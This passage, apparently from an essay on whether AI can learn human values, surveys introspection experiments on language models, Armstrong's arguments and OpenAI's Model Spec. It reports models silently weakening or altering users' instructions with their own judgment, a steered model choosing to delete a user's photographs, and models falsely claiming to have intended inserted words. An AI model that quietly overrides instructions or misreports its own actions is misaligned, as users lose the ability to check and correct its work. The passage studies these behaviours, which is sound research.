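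Lindsey requires an introspective report by a model to meet four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, which he calls grounding. This causal link must be internal to the model and not rely on the model reading its own earlier words. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, rather than just turn an impulse to say "bread" into the word. His evidence for this last condition is only indirect.

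Other models detect a change more often than they can identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. Depending on where in the network the concepts were injected, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three quarters of the time, regardless of the injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a smaller gap in Gemma-3-27B, which detected 45% of 100 new concepts and named 33%.

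Noticing a change may not require much insight either. In one condition, Singh and colleagues changed no activations but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one here too, which suggests that they were responding to anything unusual. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model identify which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It succeeded in 89.6% of trials at the best setting, but a simple classifier applied to its activations succeeded in 99.1%. Even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, a classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A preference acquired in the ordinary way may be harder to detect than these artificial changes, which evidently leave obvious traces.

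Singh and colleagues also argue that a causal link isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, without representing its own states. This matters less for learning what someone values. A thermometer is useful without any representation of what it measures, and an observer could likewise use a report that reliably tracked a person's values, however she produced it.

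### Silence and the meaning of "pain"

A state can also strongly affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a pattern that earlier researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In 80% to 83% of trials with this pattern added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp, compared with 16% to 29% of trials with a sadness pattern. Yet when Ferrara added the pain pattern during neutral tasks and then asked the model what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A simple classifier could tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern almost perfectly, so the information was still there.

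Training partly explains such silence. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers suspected that training had taught Gemma3-27B to deny having inner states, so they removed a pattern in the model that underlies its refusals. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model may say "no" because its developers trained it to answer such questions that way. The same could be true of a person brought up never to admit to wanting anything.

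But it is also unclear whether Ferrara's pattern means pain. When he had a model complete sentences ending in "I feel:" with the pattern at roughly its usual strength, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". No word for physical pain appeared in any of his 160 completions, with this pattern or any other. The model may be failing to report pain, or it may be in some other state that the researchers have misnamed. This is the same problem as with Alice's variable x, even though researchers can inspect every number in the model.

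### What a causal link leaves open

In injection experiments, unlike studies of people's values, the experimenters know the right answer because they put it there, as do experimenters who train models to have known decision weights. But a report that depends on an inner state can still be false. In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If the researchers also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that reply, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer depended on its earlier state, as a grounded report should, but the answer was false because the researchers had written the word.

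A report may also be linked to a different state from the one it names. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, which gave 32 combinations of model and feeling. Strengthening the pattern for a feeling raised its rating in 25 of them. But only nine combinations had a rating that was more closely related to its own pattern than to the pattern for one of the other feelings. Asking about a state also changed it, and asking about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. The ratings mostly matched the state after the question, but an investigator wants to know about the state before it.

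*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which a report relies on something that merely accompanies the state, such as stored knowledge of earlier choices. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on correct self-reports produces this kind of shortcut in language models. To counter this, they artificially alter the state and train the model to report the altered value, so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Using this method on a person's values would require knowing what those values had been changed to.

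Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most closely related to values in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had models choose which of two tasks to do, gave each task a score that fitted the choices, and looked for a pattern in the activations that predicted the scores. In Gemma-3-27B, they could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening the pattern for that task and weakening it for the other. The pattern also changed with the role the model was playing. It normally ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

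This is strong evidence that the pattern helps to produce the choices. But Gilg and colleagues assumed that the model chooses what it values more, so they gave higher scores to tasks that it chose more often. If they had assumed the opposite, they would have found the same pattern with a minus sign, and it would have predicted and controlled the choices equally well. They also found that several quite different patterns could track the preferences, so we can't simply pick one as the location of the model's values.

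Suppose experimenters could strengthen some state in the tea drinker's brain, and she then both took tea more often and said more firmly that she prefers it. This would rule out accounts on which she says "I prefer tea" purely from habit or politeness, with no connection to what makes her take it. It would also suggest that her planners for acting and speaking match. But both planners could still be reversed, and the state could still be a bias like that of the stocking shoppers rather than a preference.

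To settle the direction, the experimenters could adopt Lewis's later view that a state counts as wanting tea if it normally leads people to get tea. They would then need to study the state in other people as well as in her.

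## Learning to interpret people from human statements

People routinely judge which drink a woman likes without studying anyone's brain, and they mostly agree. Armstrong's explanation is that people interpret one another with similar mental machinery. If he is right, people already hold the assumptions that separate the tea drinker from her negated twin, and they reveal them whenever they comment on someone's wants or mistakes. A machine might learn the assumptions from those comments without anyone having to write them down.

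### Statements about statements

Armstrong described a procedure of this kind in 2017, in *Normative assumptions*. Researchers would collect many statements people make about what they value. They would add statements about those statements, such as "she only said that to be polite", and ordinary statements about other things. A program would then fit a model to the whole collection, with a penalty for needless complexity, and the model's outputs would count as people's values.

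This procedure can learn exceptions that the short rule of taking people literally misses. Three yes-or-no questions about the context of a remark give eight possible contexts, and so 256 possible rules for when to trust the remark. Enough labeled remarks from each context would select one of those rules, such as one that discounts "I love it" when the person who gave the gift is listening.

Armstrong objects that the labels are human statements too. If one group speaks and another labels, the program only uses the second group's biases to judge the first group's. Asking for labels on the labels restarts the endless series of questions about answers. Suppose the labelers all believe that guests who refuse a second helping are just being polite. The program will learn that people who say they are full want more food, and further labels will only make it more confident of this.

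Armstrong then asks whether anyone would be comfortable accepting the procedure's output as the *definition* of human values. The question is fair because behavior can't show whether the output is right, so choosing a procedure partly means choosing what counts as a value. He thinks this definition would have some use but probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

### Starting from emotions

His alternative starts from how people distinguish biases from values. In his three anchoring cases, a random number, a private compliment and a broadcast compliment could each raise a buyer's offer by the same amount. Only the random number clearly looks like a bias to him, so the difference must lie in what people consider relevant.

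We can't get that judgment from logic. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't contradicting herself, because everyone accepts that appetite depends on the time of day. Even a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with circular preferences a little poorer each round, doesn't prove that she is irrational. As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, she might enjoy the trades and be paying for the entertainment.

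Armstrong suggests that people decide what is relevant with the help of narratives, the stories they tell about themselves and others. In these stories, a person has a few rich emotions and concerns, such as shame, joy or honor, while small, isolated preferences are quirks that she could lose without becoming someone else. In a typical anchoring experiment, the room is calm, nobody insults anyone, and the random number has nothing to do with the buyer's life. Apart from wanting the product, the buyer has no emotion or preference in the story that could explain the higher offer, so people call it a bias. If someone had insulted the buyer or an audience had been watching, people could explain his offer by anger or a wish to protect his reputation.

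Armstrong would have researchers first choose the emotions and narratives they care about and train a program to recognize them in people. The program would then use those categories to study people's answers and ask its own questions. It would learn which answers are reliable without anyone labeling them.

He concedes that recognizing emotions also depends on human labels, but argues that people are more helpful about some distinctions than others. He suspects that a program with these categories would be less likely to go badly wrong, though he offers no test of this. He also admits that the narratives are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Suppose a man turns down a bargain because the seller insulted him. Researchers who put honor on their list will conclude that the man got what he wanted, while those who leave it out may conclude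 that he made an expensive mistake.

### Language models as interpreters

Language models now do something close to Armstrong's first procedure, although nobody has to assemble the statements and labels by hand. A model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous amount of text, much of which interprets people. In novels, advice columns and court reports, writers explain what someone wanted, when she was lying and what she came to regret. To predict such passages, the model has to continue them roughly as a human interpreter would. Hardly anyone writes that a woman who orders, drinks and praises tea must hate it and be doing the opposite of what she wants, so a model is unlikely to write it either.

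The theorem still holds, because the text is more human behavior. A model can learn from it what people would *say* the woman values. Let J be how much a typical interpreter would say she values tea, Ĵ the model's estimate of that verdict, and V how much she really values it. Then

|Ĵ − V| ≤ |Ĵ − J| + |J − V|.

Better training reduces the gap between Ĵ and J but not the gap between J and V, and treating the second gap as small is a normative assumption. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the woman drinks tea at work only because her colleagues do. Interpreters would rate her liking for it at 0.8, the model estimates 0.7, and the true value is 0.2. If further training made the model match the interpreters exactly, its error about her liking for tea would grow from 0.5 to 0.6.

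Human interpreters make some of the same mistakes. A model that learned from explanations like those of the stocking shoppers would probably also overlook the position of the stockings. A model that perfectly imitated the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments would describe what matters to a person less accurately than she does, though a model that also used her own statements could do better.

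Recent tests show that models can have some of an interpreter's skills but lack others. In Bila and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 noticed that a speaker was unreliable but almost never asked her what she meant. Horter and colleagues used a language model to spot biased judgments, a job much like that of Armstrong's labelers, and it was far better at detecting some kinds of bias than others. Neither result shows how well a model would judge whether a taste is real.

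### Is there anything beyond agreement?

Suppose a model matched human interpreters in all everyday cases. People who have thought about this disagree on whether anything important would be missing.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply to a later version of Armstrong's ideas, argues that a program would have to model people with the concepts they use themselves to apply their values correctly in new situations. At present, a woman who wants to be healthy and a woman who wants her organs to go on working as they do now will make much the same choices. With better technology, the first might happily become part machine while the second refuses. A program that had learned to describe people organ by organ could predict everything they do today and then misapply their values in the new case. The post expects that training for prediction alone would push a powerful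 program toward more detailed descriptions and away from people's own concepts, even if it also learned from human text.

A reader replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalization, which anyone who builds learning machines has to solve anyway. Human brains also represent the world in different ways, yet travelers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. The reader suggested that a program should find every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, construct cases in which the extensions lead to different conclusions, and ask people about them. For example, it could ask the woman whether she would accept an artificial heart.

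The post was defended on the grounds that people say contradictory and unconsidered things about remote possibilities, so a program could fail them even if it did exactly what they would do or would tell it to do. An analogy in the defense was a program that learns to play video games from human demonstrations and becomes better than the players it learned from. It has to work out what the players were trying to do rather than just copy their moves.

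The dispute is about whether human interpreters who had every relevant fact about someone could all agree and still be wrong. Lewis held that the principles of interpretation define what a desire is. On his view, interpreters who applied those principles perfectly would have nothing left to discover about the person's desires, though actual interpreters might apply them badly. Anyone who thinks fully informed interpreters could agree and still be wrong needs a standard other than their agreement, and nobody has supplied one that avoids normative assumptions. Designers of a machine that serves drinks can ignore the question, but it matters a good deal more for a machine that makes decisions about artificial hearts, because interpreters may have no settled judgment about those decisions for the machine to match.

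### Inferring values from other values

People are often confident about what someone values even in situations that person has never faced. Nobody has seen the tea drinker find a scorpion in her bedroom, but everyone would guess that she wouldn't want to. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), the source of the scorpion example, calls making such guesses the value generalization problem. Statistics can solve part of it. Spotify, for example, predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of other listeners, but that method has no data to use when an outcome has no precedent.

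He argues that people can make these guesses because they value most things for the sake of other things. The total value of an outcome o to someone is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much she values it for itself. Each Impact term is the difference she expects o to make to some other outcome xᵢ, weighted by how much she cares about that outcome.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.5, an impact of 1.5. If the needle is worth −0.5, the vaccination is worth 1 to her in total. Conversely, an observer who knew Miriam's beliefs and how much she dislikes needles, and saw her get the shot, could infer that the flu is worth less than about −3.3 to her.

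De Font-Reaulx criticizes standard inverse reinforcement learning for losing this structure. Given Miriam's choice, a program may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would want other protection from the flu.

The method extends what an observer already knows about someone's values, but it can't provide the starting point. If Miriam's beliefs stay the same, reversing the sign of every intrinsic value in the formula also reverses the sign of every total. A twin with these reversed values would want the flu, like needles and value the vaccination at −1, but would still get it because she acts against her values. De Font-Reaulx rules out the twin by treating values as psychological facts and assuming that people mostly act effectively to get what they want. He leaves open what a helper should do when a value rests on a false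 belief, as with a smoker who would stop if he knew the risks.

### When words, choices and regret come apart

Armstrong warns that the usual ways of measuring values may agree only because life is familiar. He imagines a town with only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature would be almost interchangeable as measurements until the first rainy day. Similarly, people who regret a choice usually say it was a mistake and avoid repeating it, so their words, choices and regrets indicate the same values. Powerful AI could put people in unfamiliar situations where these measures disagree. Armstrong adds that we would want AI to create unfamiliar situations, since a world without absolute poverty would be one.

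This could happen with the tea drinker from the earlier example, who valued coffee 3.5 more than tea and a night's sleep 5 more than a sleepless night. She might mind a sleepless night only because she is tired the next day, or she might value sleep for itself. We can't tell which from her past evenings, because she has always been tired after lying awake. Suppose someone invents a pill that replaces everything sleep does for her the next day. Coffee is now better than tea by 3.5 if she only minded being tired, but still worse by 1.5 if she values sleep for itself. She might take the pill and the coffee, say that she values a night's sleep as much as ever, and feel no regret.

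Asking whether to follow her words, her choice or her lack of regret assumes that at least one of them still measures what she values. Armstrong thinks only a theory of what values are could justify picking one. Such measures already fail in everyday life. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, and people pay to be frightened by films. Most people can tell when to discount such evidence, but they can't state the rule and don't entirely agree on it. In an online discussion of the warning, a reader proposed leaving the problem to idealized people with plenty of time to reflect. Armstrong replied that he would not trust them to notice every difficulty in time.

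De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic because he is considering a different kind of novelty. An unprecedented catastrophe would damage nearly everything people care about, so almost any reasonable method would show that they don't want it. The sleep pill, however, separates two things that had always gone together, and her known values don't determine which of them she cared about.

### Serving people without finding their preferences

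*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. It criticizes four common assumptions: that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

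In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding. Someone may also hold values that she can't weigh on a single scale. A woman choosing between a job abroad and a home near her sister may have no preference until she makes up her mind. Even then, a score for each option would leave out her reasons for choosing, and her preference might change in another context.

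Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, which everyone affected would negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. This avoids some of the difficulty, because a good waiter can bring the tea a customer ordered without proving that she doesn't want the opposite. But people would negotiate the standard in words, so someone would still have to assume they meant what they said. An assistant would also still have to work out what each request means.

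OpenAI already publishes a standard of this kind, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of October 29, 2026, which makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of four other values. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and should normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value. This rule covers requests, which are an easier case than the general link between speech and desire, for which Lewis couldn't state a principle.

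Applied to a machine that helps the tea drinker, the rule has these consequences.

| What she tells the machine | Interpretation the rule excludes | What the machine still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea, please" | She dislikes tea and gives her orders backwards | How strong to make it |
| "Coffee, please", at ten in the evening | She really wants to sleep, so secretly serving decaffeinated coffee is what she wants | Whether to mention the caffeine |
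| "No sugar today" | She never wants sugar | Whether tomorrow is different |
| "Clear the table" | She wants everything on it thrown away | What to keep, and whether to ask |

The second row follows from a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. Under the same approach, a model could tell de Font-Reaulx's smoker about the risks, and the choice would remain his.

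Other provisions explain the third row. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under these provisions, a model should not turn a one-time request into a lasting preference and should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference can fill a gap where nobody has given an instruction, but it must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the situation is unclear or a mistake would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed.

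The fourth row resembles an example in the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, in which a model asked to clean up a user's desktop deletes all her files. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new version, too, models should grasp what people want and not just follow their words. The rule therefore excludes both extreme literalness and private theories about a person's true wishes, and leaves the wide area between them to judgment. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

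According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may ask OpenAI's models for an answer from a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt that view just because it thinks she would like to hear it, even if it guesses correctly. OpenAI's safety rules also take priority over a developer's instructions, which take priority over a user's, so a café owner could stop the café's ordering assistant from serving a drink that the customer plainly wants.

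OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the revision, defends this structure by arguing that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. It also argues that greater intelligence can't by itself show how to trade one value against another. These are reasons to leave decisions to people even when their instructions are imperfect evidence of what they value. The rule would serve the negated twin badly, since she would get the tea she ordered and dislikes, but the case for it doesn't depend on proving that no such people exist.

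OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found that some models often replace a user's instructions with their own judgment. AlShikh gave 15 models from several developers 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did so most, in 42.8% and 29.7% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 12.4%, and the 13 models other than the two Claude models averaged 5.8%.

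These figures measure whether a model followed an instruction openly, not whether it understood what the user wanted. The user might have welcomed some of the changes. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models admitted in 75.4% of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. These admissions are also verbal reports, and they may be wrong. In Lindsey's experiments, an earlier Claude model claimed to have intended a word that the researchers had inserted. The changes themselves are easier to establish, because anyone can compare the draft with the instruction. But a user who trusts the draft may never check, and then she can't tell the model that it guessed wrong.
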